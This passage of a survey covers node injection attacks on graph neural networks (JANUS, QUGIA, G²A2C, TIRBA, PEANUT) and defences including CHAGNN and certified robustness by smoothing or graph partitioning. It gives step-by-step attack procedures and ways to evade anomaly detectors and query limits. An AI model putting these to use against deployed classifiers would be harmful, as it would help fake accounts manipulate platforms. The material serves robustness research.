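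The evidence that JANUS evades detection is thin because it comes from one detector on one dataset. On ogbn-products, Isolation Forest had an AUC of 0.48 on JANUS's nodes and 0.90 on those of TDGIA with HAO. HAO is a weak comparison there because Tao and colleagues had found that it made TDGIA's nodes less normal. Zhang and colleagues tested TDGIA with CANA against GNNGuard and FLAG, a form of adversarial training, but did not report an Isolation Forest score for that combination.

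In that test, JANUS caused GNNGuard to misclassify 93.2% of the targets in ogbn-products, compared with 84.1% for TDGIA with CANA and 90.9% for TDGIA with HAO. The attacker injected 2,099 nodes with seven links each, which increased the number of links in the graph by over a third.

### Starting from a copy of the target

The attack that Liu and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025 begins with a node that is already well disguised. They call it QUGIA. Instead of using a surrogate, it sends queries to the target model:

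1. Choose a target with many neighbours in the test set.
2. Link a new node to the target and to some of those neighbours.
3. Copy the target's features to the new node.
4. Change a fixed number of features and query the model. Keep the change if it brings the target and its neighbours closer to being misclassified.
5. Repeat, giving preference to features that seem to have mattered in earlier attempts.

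In a graph with homophily, an injected node that copies the target's features should also resemble the target's neighbours. Changing a few yes-or-no features hardly reduces the similarity. If the target has 20 words and the copy has those plus five others, their cosine similarity is still 0.89, far above the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.2 that Chen and colleagues mostly used for pruning.

The table gives average accuracy with 5% injected nodes, from the same test as the earlier figures for TDGIA with and without HAO. These figures, too, probably leave out nodes that the models already misclassified. The table also shows the most damaging of the seven other attacks in each case.

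| Dataset | Undefended, QUGIA | Undefended, best other | Homophily defenders, QUGIA | Homophily defenders, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 89.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 91.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% |
| Pubmed | 82.0% | 92.4% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 77.8% | 88.1% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

QUGIA did about as much damage to the homophily defenders as to the undefended models, so it largely avoids HAO's trade-off. But QUGIA could adjust its nodes using outputs from the model it was attacking, including each homophily defender, while most of the other attacks relied on a surrogate model.

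Liu and colleagues describe QUGIA as unnoticeable but did not test it with an anomaly detector. Continuous features could make the attack detectable, because QUGIA sets each one it changes to the lowest or highest value found in the graph. HBOS and COPOD look for such rare values.

### No detector learned from the attacks

An attack that fools one detector may fail against another, so it matters which ones it had a chance to adapt to.

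| Attack | Adapted to | Anomaly detectors it had not adapted to | Detector trained on known injected nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANA | its own discriminator | COPOD, PCA, HBOS, Isolation Forest, autoencoder | none |
| GANI | a surrogate GNN | DOMINANT | none |
| JANUS | its own discriminator and the target model | Isolation Forest | none |
| QUGIA | the target model | none | none |

CANA had the broadest test, but all of these detectors look for unusual nodes without labels showing which ones are fake. A platform that has caught some fake accounts can use them as training examples. The discriminators in CANA and JANUS do learn from labelled examples, but the attack keeps adapting to them. A more demanding test would freeze the attack, train a new detector on half of the injected nodes and measure how many of the other half it finds.

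*A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) warned that detectors need to adapt quickly to attackers who try to evade them, and that very few studies had looked at disguised anomalies in graphs. The four attacks have since provided useful examples for such studies, but their experiments don't show how long the disguises would keep working.

### CHAGNN: cleaning the graph with predicted labels

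A defender can also remove suspicious links and leave the nodes in place, so a false alarm costs a real user one link instead of an account. GNNGuard does this by comparing nodes' internal representations. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation*, compare the classes that the model itself predicts. Their defence, CHAGNN, is for poisoning attacks and works in rounds:

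1. Train a GCN on the poisoned graph and predict a class for every unlabelled node.
2. List the links from unlabelled nodes to nodes of a different class, using known labels where available.
3. Score each link by how much the two nodes' class probabilities differ.
4. Delete 10% of the listed links, choosing at random but favouring high scores.
5. Continue training on the cleaned graph and return to step 2, for up to five rounds.

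The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose a node has probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes. Its link to a node with 0.49 and 0.51 scores 0.29, and its link to a node with 0.01 and 0.99 scores 0.92. CHAGNN deletes links with probability proportional to the exponential of the score, so it is almost twice as likely to delete the second link.

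Predicted labels are sometimes wrong, so CHAGNN will delete some good links. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for two classes and a model with accuracy $p$, the expected harm from a deletion is less than $2p(1-p)$ times the expected benefit. At 80% accuracy, this factor is 0.32. The proof uses a simplified graph and model, and assumes that the model's errors on different nodes are independent. Independence is doubtful under attack, since one injected node can cause the model to misclassify several neighbours at once.

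The next table shows accuracy under TDGIA with 10% injected nodes. AdaEdge, an earlier method, also uses predicted labels but deletes links without scoring them first.

| Dataset | No attack | GCN | GNNGuard | AdaEdge | CHAGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 84.6% | 67.8% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Cora | 81.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Citeseer | 71.5% | 60.2% | 64.4% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
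| Pubmed | 85.0% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 79.7% |

CHAGNN recovered over half of the lost accuracy on all four graphs. GNNGuard did worse than the plain GCN on two of them, although Chen and colleagues had found that TDGIA barely affected it on Cora. They attacked GNNGuard after training, whereas here it was trained on the poisoned graph.

Deleting too many links can lower accuracy when few nodes are injected, because most of the deleted links are then genuine. Against a weaker attack on Citeseer, CHAGNN's accuracy was 70.4%, below the undefended GCN's 70.7%.

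Zhu and colleagues did not test CHAGNN against disguised nodes. It might work well against GANI, which links its nodes to papers from other classes. An attack that has already succeeded is harder to handle. If an injected node has caused the target to be misclassified into the injected node's class, their predicted labels match, so CHAGNN keeps the fake link. The target's genuine neighbours now appear to be in a different class, and CHAGNN may delete their links instead.

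## Attacks that know little about the target model, 2022 to 2026

An attack built on a surrogate model may fail on the target model. The attacker can instead test injected nodes on the target, as QUGIA does. The success of this approach depends on what the target returns. Most of these attacks need its output scores, such as the probability of each class, but one needs only the predicted class. The simplest methods make no queries and place nodes using the graph alone.

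### G²A2C: learning from output scores

NIPA used reinforcement learning but calculated its rewards on a surrogate model. In February 2022, *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that takes its rewards from the target model instead. A revised paper, *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), renamed the attack G²A2C. G²A2C is an evasion attack that targets one node at a time, and the attacker knows the graph and all node features.

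The state is the current graph, including everything the attacker has added so far. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. A node generator looks at the area around the target and produces the features of a new node.
2. An edge sampler gives each possible neighbour a probability, draws one and links the new node to it.
3. The attacker queries the target model on the enlarged graph and calculates a reward.
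4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the target's class changes or the node has used up its links. If the budget allows another node, the attack returns to step 1.

If $p_t$ is the probability of the target's original class before a link and $p_{t+1}$ is the probability afterwards, the reward for the link is

$$r_t = \ln p_t - \ln p_{t+1}.$$

The attacker gets a reward of 0.41 for a link that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and 0.69 for a second link that lowers it to 0.3. It also gets a bonus for changing the class. Generating a node brings no reward by itself, because a node without links has no effect on the target.

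Rewarding partial progress made the attack much more effective. With three injected nodes per target, the first version of the attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora to 57.1%, compared with 71.3% when Ju and colleagues rewarded only changes in accuracy.

### Why the attack needs no gradient from the target

G²A2C is an actor-critic method. The node generator and edge sampler are the actor, which chooses the actions. The critic is another network that predicts the total reward still to come, $V_t$. After a simulated attack, the attacker compares this prediction with the reward actually received from that step onwards, $R_t$, and trains the actor to minimise

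$$-\log \pi(a_t)\,(R_t - V_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the actor gave to the action it took. If the action earned more than predicted, training makes it more likely in future. If it earned less, training makes it less likely.

The attacker only has to differentiate $\pi$, which comes from the attacker's own networks. The target model's scores enter the formula as plain numbers, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the model calculated them.

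Sampling actions also avoids a problem with Q-learning, the method NIPA used. Q-learning has to estimate a value for each option, and there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 words out of 1,000. G²A2C's generator instead outputs a probability for each word and rounds the sampled result to zeros and ones. For continuous features, it outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws the features from it.

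### Does avoiding a surrogate help?

The table shows the share of nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attacker could add one node with one link per target. G-NIA and TDGIA used a surrogate GCN.

| Dataset | No attack | G-NIA | TDGIA | G²A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.4% | 24.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| Citeseer | 21.1% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Pubmed | 21.9% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| Reddit (sample) | 8.5% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
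| ogbn-products (sample) | 24.3% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% |

G²A2C also did best on the other three datasets. Ju and colleagues argue that it has an advantage over attacks that rely on a surrogate, because the surrogate may differ from the target model. If so, its lead should grow when the target is not a GCN. The next table gives the average lead on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, calculated from their results.

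| Target model | Lead over G-NIA | Lead over TDGIA |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 10.2 points | 6.3 points |
| SGC | 11.3 points | 3.6 points |
| GAT | 15.9 points | 4.1 points |
| APPNP | 12.1 points | 8.3 points |

G²A2C's lead over G-NIA grew, but its lead over TDGIA shrank for two of the three other models. Avoiding a surrogate therefore seems to explain only part of G²A2C's advantage.

### TIRBA: connecting the choice of features and links

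G²A2C chooses a node's features before choosing its links. Lan and Yuan argue that this weakens the coordination between the two. Their July 2026 attack, TIRBA, is also an actor-critic method, but its feature and link networks exchange information. Each network has two layers and, after the first, receives the other's intermediate results along with a representation of the target.

TIRBA also biases the feature generator towards the target's second most likely class. It averages the features of known nodes in that class and makes the generator more likely to pick words that are common there. The critic receives the difference between the target's representation and the average of its neighbours' representations, which helps it detect when an injected node has made the target differ from its neighbours.

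Lan and Yuan tested TIRBA on four citation networks and four kinds of GNN, again with one node and one link per target. These are the error rates for a GCN:

| Dataset | No attack | Random node | G²A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| Pubmed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 81.2% | 88.8% |

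TIRBA did best in all 16 combinations of dataset and model, with error rates from 47.0% to 94.0%. On average, it was 17.7 points ahead of G²A2C.

However, these tests don't show that choosing links and features together helps. TIRBA always links the new node to the target first, so it has no links to choose unless the budget allows more than one. The hint about the second class probably contributed more, since removing it weakened the attack most.

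TIRBA may also have had more freedom in choosing features. It generates values between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't describe rounding them. The penalty for using too many words limits the sum of these values, so an attacker could set all 1,433 words in Cora to 0.01 and use only about 14 words' worth of the budget. This might help explain why TIRBA beat PGD in every test, even though PGD had access to the target model's gradients.

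Lan and Yuan say the attacker can make only a limited number of queries but don't give the limit, so we can't tell whether TIRBA needed more queries than G²A2C to get these results.

### Seeing only the predicted class

Many systems show only a decision, without probabilities. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* presents an attack designed for this case. The target model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, instead of single nodes. Zhou, Dong and colleagues wrote the paper as a course project in June 2022 and posted it in November 2023.

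The attacker first adds nodes with plausible features, such as atom types in the same proportions as in the original molecule. The attacker then keeps those features fixed and searches for changes to the new nodes' links. A single query shows only whether the predicted class has changed, so the attacker needs another way to measure progress.

The solution is to give each possible link change a number and multiply all the numbers by a growing factor $\lambda$. A change takes effect once its multiplied number reaches 0.5. With two possible changes numbered 0.8 and 0.6, the first takes effect at $\lambda = 0.625$ and the second at about 0.83. If the class changes only when both are in place, the distance to the class boundary in this direction is about 0.83.

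The attacker can find this distance by trying different values of $\lambda$. Unlike the class, the distance changes gradually as the attacker adjusts the numbers, so it can guide the search towards fewer link changes.

The table gives success rates when the injected nodes initially link to the best-connected node. They exclude graphs that the model had already misclassified.

| Dataset | Up to 10% injected nodes | Up to 15% injected nodes |
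|---|---|---|
| COIL-DEL, objects in 100 classes | 50.4% | 63.9% |
| IMDB-BINARY, groups of actors | 27.6% | 54.0% |
| NCI1, chemical compounds | 47.4% | 63.2% |

In 72 of the 184 successful attacks on COIL-DEL at the higher budget, adding the nodes with their initial links changed the class without any search.

The attack was also not subtle on NCI1, where it changed an average of 128 to 186 links per graph, although the average compound has only 32 links. Adding atoms turns a compound into a different one, so the model's new answer might be correct.

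In another test on COIL-DEL, Zhou and colleagues gave the injected nodes features unlike those of the best-connected node, and the attack needed an average of 544 to 823 queries per graph. At a budget of 20% injected nodes, adding them gradually took 30% more queries than adding them all at once. It changed fewer links but raised the success rate only from 71.2% to 71.5%.

### PEANUT: one query and an eigenvector

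The attack in *PEANUT*, published in March 2026, queries the model once on the original graph and receives the outputs for every node. It doesn't use a surrogate. For models that classify whole graphs, it needs the nodes' internal representations, which a real system would rarely reveal.

In the basic version, all the injected nodes' features are zero. They do damage by passing information between real nodes that would otherwise be far apart. For a linear two-layer GNN, the injected nodes change the outputs of the real nodes by

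$$V V^{\top} X W,$$

where $V$ holds the strength of each new link. The attack tries to make this change as large as possible while limiting the sum of the squared link strengths. The best solution is to make each injected node's links proportional to the dominant eigenvector of $(XW)(XW)^{\top}$. The attacker doesn't know $XW$, so the attack uses the model's outputs in its place.

Suppose three nodes have outputs of 3, 4 and 0. The eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the attacker links the new node to the first two nodes with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. This changes the outputs by (3, 4, 0), a vector of length 5. A single link of strength 1 to the second node would change them by only (0, 4, 0).

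A large change in the outputs doesn't necessarily cause errors. If all of a node's scores double, for example, its predicted class stays the same. The paper acknowledges this, but its experiments still show large drops in accuracy. The next table gives the drop in percentage points for SGC, a linear GNN. "Random" means the attacker chose the link strengths at random.

| Dataset | Injected nodes | G²A2C | ATDGIA | Random | PEANUT |
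|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cora | 5% | 9.8 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
| Citeseer | 5% | 5.2 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Pubmed | 1% | 13.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Pubmed | 5% | 20.1 | 11.4 | 29.4 | 35.5 |

The random attack's success suggests that the unusual budget matters more than the eigenvector. With 5% injected nodes on Cora, the budget allows roughly 650 ordinary links. But because it limits the sum of squared link strengths, the attacker can instead use all 366,000 possible links at a strength of about 0.04 each. These strengths add up to over 15,000, more than twenty times the total for the ordinary links.

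A paper cannot make 4% of a citation, so a system that accepts only whole links would block this version of the attack. Averaging over neighbours can also limit the damage. On Cora, the attack lowered the accuracy of GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours, by 51.7 points, but by only 4.7 points when GIN averaged instead. However, when the injected nodes had random features instead of zeros, the accuracy of GraphSAGE, which also averages, fell by 54.5 points.

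### Other tasks, and attacks that use only the graph

*PEANUT* also tests its attack on whole-graph classification, molecular property prediction and traffic forecasting. The attack worked on all three tasks, but simple methods often did as well or better. One of them sets link strengths according to how many links each real node has, so it needs only the graph and makes no queries.

In molecular property prediction, the eigenvector attack did the most damage on three of five datasets. With five injected nodes, it roughly doubled the error on ESOL, from 0.42 to 0.86. On AQSOL, it raised the error from 1.5 to 8.2, but the method based on link counts raised it to 11.5. In whole-graph classification, accuracy usually fell, although a larger budget did not always lower it further.

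Traffic forecasting is the most natural use for fractional links, because traffic networks often use link strengths to represent distances between sensors. At the largest budget on PEMSD7(L), a network of 1,026 sensors, the eigenvector attack raised the average error from 3.5 to 5.8. Random link strengths raised it to 8.7, and strengths based on link counts raised it to 9.7. An attacker might therefore gain nothing from querying the model.

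### Queries or a surrogate?

The attacks differ greatly in how many queries they need:

| Attack | What a query returns | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| G²A2C | class probabilities | one per added link, repeated throughout training |
| TIRBA | class probabilities | limited, but the paper gives no number |
| QUGIA | class probabilities | up to a fixed limit per injected node |
| Hard-label attack | predicted class | 544 to 823 per graph on COIL-DEL |
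| PEANUT | outputs for every node | 1 |
| TDGIA | none needed | 0 |

Ju and colleagues don't report the total number of queries G²A2C uses, but it could be high. The first version stopped training after 100 rounds without improvement, and the revised version stopped after three. If each round attacks 1,000 test papers once, those final rounds alone take at least 100,000 queries in the first version and 3,000 in the revised one.

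PEANUT's single query may also take thousands of requests in practice. If a system classifies only one node per request, the attacker would need 2,708 for Cora and 19,717 for Pubmed.

*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) says queries take little effort because the model only has to make a prediction, and the attacker can store the answers to avoid repeating a query. This is true of computation, but on a live platform the attacker may have to create the fake account and its links before seeing their effect. G²A2C tries many links that it later discards, and each one would be a real follow or friend request. PEANUT avoids this by querying only the original graph.

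Training a surrogate takes computing time, but the attacker can do it privately and reuse the surrogate for many targets. Training also requires labels, which need not come from the target model's training data. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), the attacker trains a surrogate on the labels of a small set of test nodes.

Querying the target model doesn't always save computing time either. Ju and colleagues say the main limitation of their attack, G²A2C, is its lack of parallel computation, since each action depends on the one before. G²A2C was so slow in the PEANUT experiments that it was run only three to five times, compared with ten for the other attacks. A surrogate model therefore seems better when queries are slow or easily noticed, and direct queries when the attacker can make many of them unnoticed.

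### Rate limits and query monitoring

None of the papers described here tested rate limits or query monitoring. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the hard-label attack on one COIL-DEL graph would take between five and nine days. G²A2C's 100,000 queries would take almost three years, and 3,000 queries would take a month. The attacker could shorten this by using several accounts, unless the platform noticed that the queries all concerned the same target.

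A platform could also reveal less in each answer. If it rounded probabilities to one decimal place, a link that lowered a probability from 0.94 to 0.91 would seem to have no effect and would earn G²A2C no reward. Showing only the predicted class would leave G²A2C, TIRBA and QUGIA without the scores they rely on. The hard-label attack and attacks based on a surrogate would still work.

The closest available evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who limited G²A2C to as many queries per node as QUGIA. With 5% injected nodes on Cora, the undefended models averaged 95.3% accuracy under G²A2C. It did less damage than TDGIA, which makes no queries, and much less than QUGIA. A query limit that makes one attack ineffective may therefore do little against another that uses its queries better.

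## Proofs that bound the damage, 2023 onwards

Experiments can't show that a model is safe, because a defence that survives every attack tested may still fail against the next one. GNNGuard, for example, withstood TDGIA on Cora but not TDGIA with HAO.

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. For injection attacks, the budget is usually the number of injected nodes, $m$, and the number of links each may have, $d$. The certificates described here put no limit on the injected nodes' features and hold even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

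A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. Worst-case accuracy under attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under any real attack.

Nodes injected after training can't affect an MLP, so it needs no proof that bounds the damage. A certificate for a GNN is therefore only useful if the certified accuracy is higher than an MLP's ordinary accuracy.

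### Randomised smoothing

There are too many possible attacks to check one by one. Randomised smoothing changes the model so that the defender doesn't have to. The defender makes many copies of the graph, randomly deletes part of each, runs a GNN on every copy and takes the majority vote. An injected node can only influence the copies in which at least one of its links survives. If few enough copies are affected, the attacker can't overturn the vote.

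Sparsity-aware smoothing was designed in 2020 for attacks that edit links. Its adaptation to injection randomly deletes each link with probability $p_e$, so if an attacker injects $m$ nodes with $d$ links each, all of their links disappear with probability $p_e^{md}$. At $p_e = 0.8$, a single injected node with five links loses all of them in 33% of the randomized copies of the graph. To certify any prediction against ten such nodes, the defender would have to delete more than 98.6% of the graph's links.

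Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, delete whole nodes as well as single links. A deleted node loses all its links at once but keeps its features, so the model can still classify it. If the method deletes each node with probability $p_n$, a link from a surviving injected node to a real one disappears with probability $q = p_e + p_n - p_e p_n$. The probability that all the attacker's links disappear is then

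$$\tilde p = \bigl(p_n + (1-p_n)\,q^{\,d}\bigr)^m.$$

Let $p_A$ be the winning class's share of the votes on the original graph and $p_B$ the runner-up's share. In the worst case, every copy with a surviving injected link votes for the runner-up. The winner then keeps a share of $\tilde p\,p_A$, and the runner-up has $\tilde p\,p_B + 1 - \tilde p$. The prediction cannot change if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1.$$

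Since the lead $p_A - p_B$ is at most 1, this can only hold if $\tilde p$ exceeds one half.

Suppose that $p_n = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.8$, and the attacker injects ten nodes with five links each. Then $q = 0.98$, each injected node loses all its links with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.98^5 \approx 0.990$, and all ten do so with probability 0.908. If the winning class had 75% of the votes and the runner-up 15%, the attack could at worst change the vote to 68% against 23%, so the prediction is safe. It would remain safe with up to 48 injected nodes, and the limit would rise only to 71 if the original vote were unanimous.

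In practice, the defender has to estimate the vote shares from a sample. Lai and colleagues used 100,000 copies for evasion attacks and set the confidence level so that the guarantee has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. The model abstains if the two leading classes are too close.

### Certified accuracy after training

The table shows results for injected nodes with up to five links each. Each figure is the best over several smoothing settings, so the figures in a row may come from different settings.

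| Evasion attack | No injected nodes | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, sparsity-aware | 80.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML, bi-smoothing | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Citeseer, sparsity-aware | 70.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer, bi-smoothing | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Bi-smoothing's certified accuracy hardly falls as the attacker's budget grows, but even before any attack the smoothed model is less accurate than an ordinary GCN, which reached 81.6% on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer.

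The strong thinning also makes the smoothed model very similar to an MLP. At $p_n = 0.9$, the target loses all its links in at least 90% of the copies, and the GNN must classify it from its own features. With $p_e = 0.8$ as well, a link between two real nodes survives in only 0.2% of the copies, which leaves an average of about 17 of Cora-ML's 8,416 links in each copy.

Lai and colleagues discarded settings whose clean accuracy was no higher than an MLP's, but the remaining settings may be only slightly more accurate than an MLP. For comparison, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.0% accuracy for an MLP on Cora-ML, though with more than twice as many training labels.

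### Certified accuracy against poisoning

To certify against poisoning, the defender has to train a new model on each copy, so Lai and colleagues used 1,000 copies instead of 100,000. They tested two versions, both of which leave isolated nodes out of training. The "include" version still classifies these nodes, while the "exclude" version skips the vote on a node in any copy where that node is isolated.

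They also compared both versions with bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of nodes. Bagging has to certify against injected nodes with unlimited links, so it faces a stronger attacker than the other methods do.

| Poisoning attack | No injected nodes | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, sparsity-aware | 83.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML, bagging | 74.4% | 35.4% | 16.3% | 0% |
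| Cora-ML, include | 77.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Cora-ML, exclude | 81.9% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| Citeseer, sparsity-aware | 74.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer, bagging | 68.1% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Citeseer, include | 73.4% | 49.3% | 44.3% | 32.1% |
| Citeseer, exclude | 71.7% | 53.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The exclude version seems much better, but its guarantee assumes that the attacker adds no more links to a node than the node already has. A paper with one link could therefore receive only one from the attacker, whereas AFGSM had a budget of 20 links for each target.

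Some of the exclude version's results also seem inconsistent with its theorem. At $p_e = 0.1$ and $p_n = 0.9$, 20 injected nodes with five links each lose all their links in only 46% of the copies. As before, the theorem's condition can't hold when this share is below one half, yet the reported certified accuracy on Cora-ML is 42.9%, possibly because the vote shares were calculated only from copies in which the node voted. The theorem defines them over all copies, so these figures may be too high.

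### The gap between the proof and a real attack

Lai and colleagues also tested their poisoning versions against an attack with HAO. The attack was fairly mild, since 50 injected nodes lowered an undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML only from 81.6% to 76.4%.

The include version with light thinning ($p_e = 0.1$, $p_n = 0.7$) did better than the GCN under attack, with accuracy falling only from 81.4% to 80.8%. But it couldn't certify any predictions against ten injected nodes. With heavy thinning ($p_e = 0.8$, $p_n = 0.9$), it had 31.1% certified accuracy against ten nodes, but its accuracy without an attack was only 57.1%. The defender therefore had to choose between a guarantee and high accuracy under the tested attack.

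At 50 injected nodes, the heavily thinned model had 54.3% accuracy and 0.8% certified accuracy. Its accuracy under the worst attack could be anywhere between the two. The proof counts any surviving injected link as a lost vote, even if the link is far from the target and the injected node's features are harmless.

### One set of injected nodes for all targets

A single-node certificate also assumes the attacker can design a new attack for every target. In practice, an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use the same injected nodes against all the targets, and a link used on one target is not available for another. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, used this constraint to prove a stronger guarantee against evasion attacks. They kept the random deletion of nodes and links but bounded the number of targets in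 a set whose predictions one attack could change.

Their certificate also takes distance into account. In a two-layer GNN, an injected node can only reach a target through a path of one or two links. With $s = (1-p_e)(1-p_n)$, a one-link path survives the thinning with probability at most $s$, and a two-link path with probability at most $s^2$. If the attacker has $a$ one-link paths and $b$ two-link paths to a target, the probability that at least one survives is at most

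$$1 - (1-s)^a(1-s^2)^b.$$

The prediction is safe if the attack can change fewer votes than half the winning class's lead, because each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two.

For example, let $p_e = 0.7$ and $p_n = 0.9$, so that $s = 0.03$. A target with a lead of 60 percentage points is safe until the bound reaches 0.3, which takes 12 direct links. An attacker with 20 injected nodes and six links per node has 120 links, so using direct links alone, the attacker could threaten at most ten such targets.

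### Finding the worst attack

Two-link paths make the calculation harder because one injected link can create paths to many targets. Lai and colleagues therefore wrote the attacker's choice as an optimisation problem. Let $z_v$ be 1 if the certificate fails for target $v$ and 0 otherwise. In the notation of the enlarged adjacency matrix, the problem is

$$\max_{V,\,B,\,z}\; \sum_{v \in T} z_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha\,(V\mathbf 1)_v + \beta\,\bigl((AV+VB)\mathbf 1\bigr)_v \;\ge\; c_v z_v,$$

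with at most $d$ links per injected node. The first term counts direct links to $v$, and the second counts two-link paths through a real node or another injected one. Taking logarithms of the earlier bound gives the constants $\alpha = -\ln(1-s)$, $\beta = -\ln(1-s^2)$ and $c_v = -\ln(1-\ell_v/2)$, where $\ell_v$ is the winning class's lead at $v$.

Solving this exactly is very slow for large budgets, because every possible link is a yes-or-no choice and $VB$ is a product of unknowns. Lai and colleagues replaced the product with new variables and linear constraints, and allowed fractions in place of zeros and ones. This gives a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly.

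The guarantee remains valid because the relaxed problem allows every attack that the original does, plus some impossible ones. It can overcount the lost predictions but never undercount them. If flipping a target takes 12 links, for example, six links do not flip it, but the relaxed problem may count them as half a lost prediction.

A standard relaxation needs a new variable for each target and each pair of injected nodes, or a million variables for 100 targets and 100 injected nodes. The paper's own relaxation needs only one for each target and injected node, or 10,000. With 160 injected nodes, it took less than 90 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for the standard relaxation. It also certified more predictions. On Cora-ML with 140 injected nodes, $p_e = 0.7$ and $p_n = 0.9$, it certified 56.4% of the targets, compared with 17.8% for the standard relaxation.

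### When the single-node certificate is better

The next table compares the two certificates on 100 targets that the model had classified correctly, so the percentages are not accuracies over the whole test set. Each injected node could have up to six links on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

| Dataset and smoothing | Certificate | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | 140 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
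| Cora-ML, $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ | single-node | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | collective | 95.0% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Cora-ML, $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.9$ | single-node | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer, $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ | single-node | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The single-node certificate fails for every target at once when $\tilde p$ drops to one half. For Cora-ML with both probabilities at 0.9, this limit is 118 injected nodes by the formula. The collective certificate weakens gradually because extra injected nodes threaten only a few more targets at a time.

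Below the limit, however, the single-node certificate did better in these tests, partly because of the relaxation. With up to 12 injected nodes, the share certified by the exact solution stayed nearly constant, while the linear programme's share fell by about 5%. A defender can calculate both certificates from the same votes and use whichever certifies more targets.

### Certificates without random sampling, 2025

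*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides the graph into a fixed number of parts instead of sampling random copies. It treats each link as two one-way links and assigns all of a node's outgoing links to the same part. An injected node can then send information to real nodes in only one part, however many links it has, so it can change at most one part's vote. If 45 of 60 parts vote for class A and 10 for class B, the prediction is safe against 17 injected nodes. The guarantee is certain because it doesn't rely on a sample.

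Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy when the attacker makes 200 changes, each of which can be an injected node with unlimited links. They also tested the method on a network of two million Amazon products, while the smoothing experiments had used graphs of about 3,000 nodes.

But tolerating 200 changed votes requires at least 400 parts. A target with six neighbours can receive information from them in at most six parts. In the other 394 or more, the GNN receives only the target's own features and makes the prediction it would make without any links, so that prediction wins the majority vote. This is true of every node with fewer than 200 neighbours. The graph may still have helped during training, but at test time the certificate mostly covers predictions that don't use the graph.

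*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to poisoning by training a separate model on each part. With 50 parts, the method can certify predictions against up to 25 injected nodes with unlimited links. It outperformed both versions of bi-smoothing in the paper's tests, even though bi-smoothing had to allow for only five links per injected node. Dividing the graph lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML, but only from 86% to 85% on Pubmed.

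Gosch and colleagues later found that this method's certified accuracy was consistently below the accuracy of an MLP. They tested it against link edits, but the comparison should hold for injection too. If injected nodes stay out of the labelled training set, as Li and colleagues assume, they can't affect an MLP during training either.

Gosch and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to these graphs having too few links to divide. When Cora-ML is split into more than 50 parts, each part has almost no links left. They therefore predict likely links within each part and add them before training the final models. This restored clean accuracy to roughly 70% to 80%, even with hundreds of parts.

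The certificate covers changes to links and labels, but not injected nodes. It would not automatically extend to injection, because an injected node could appear in every part and receive predicted links in all of them.

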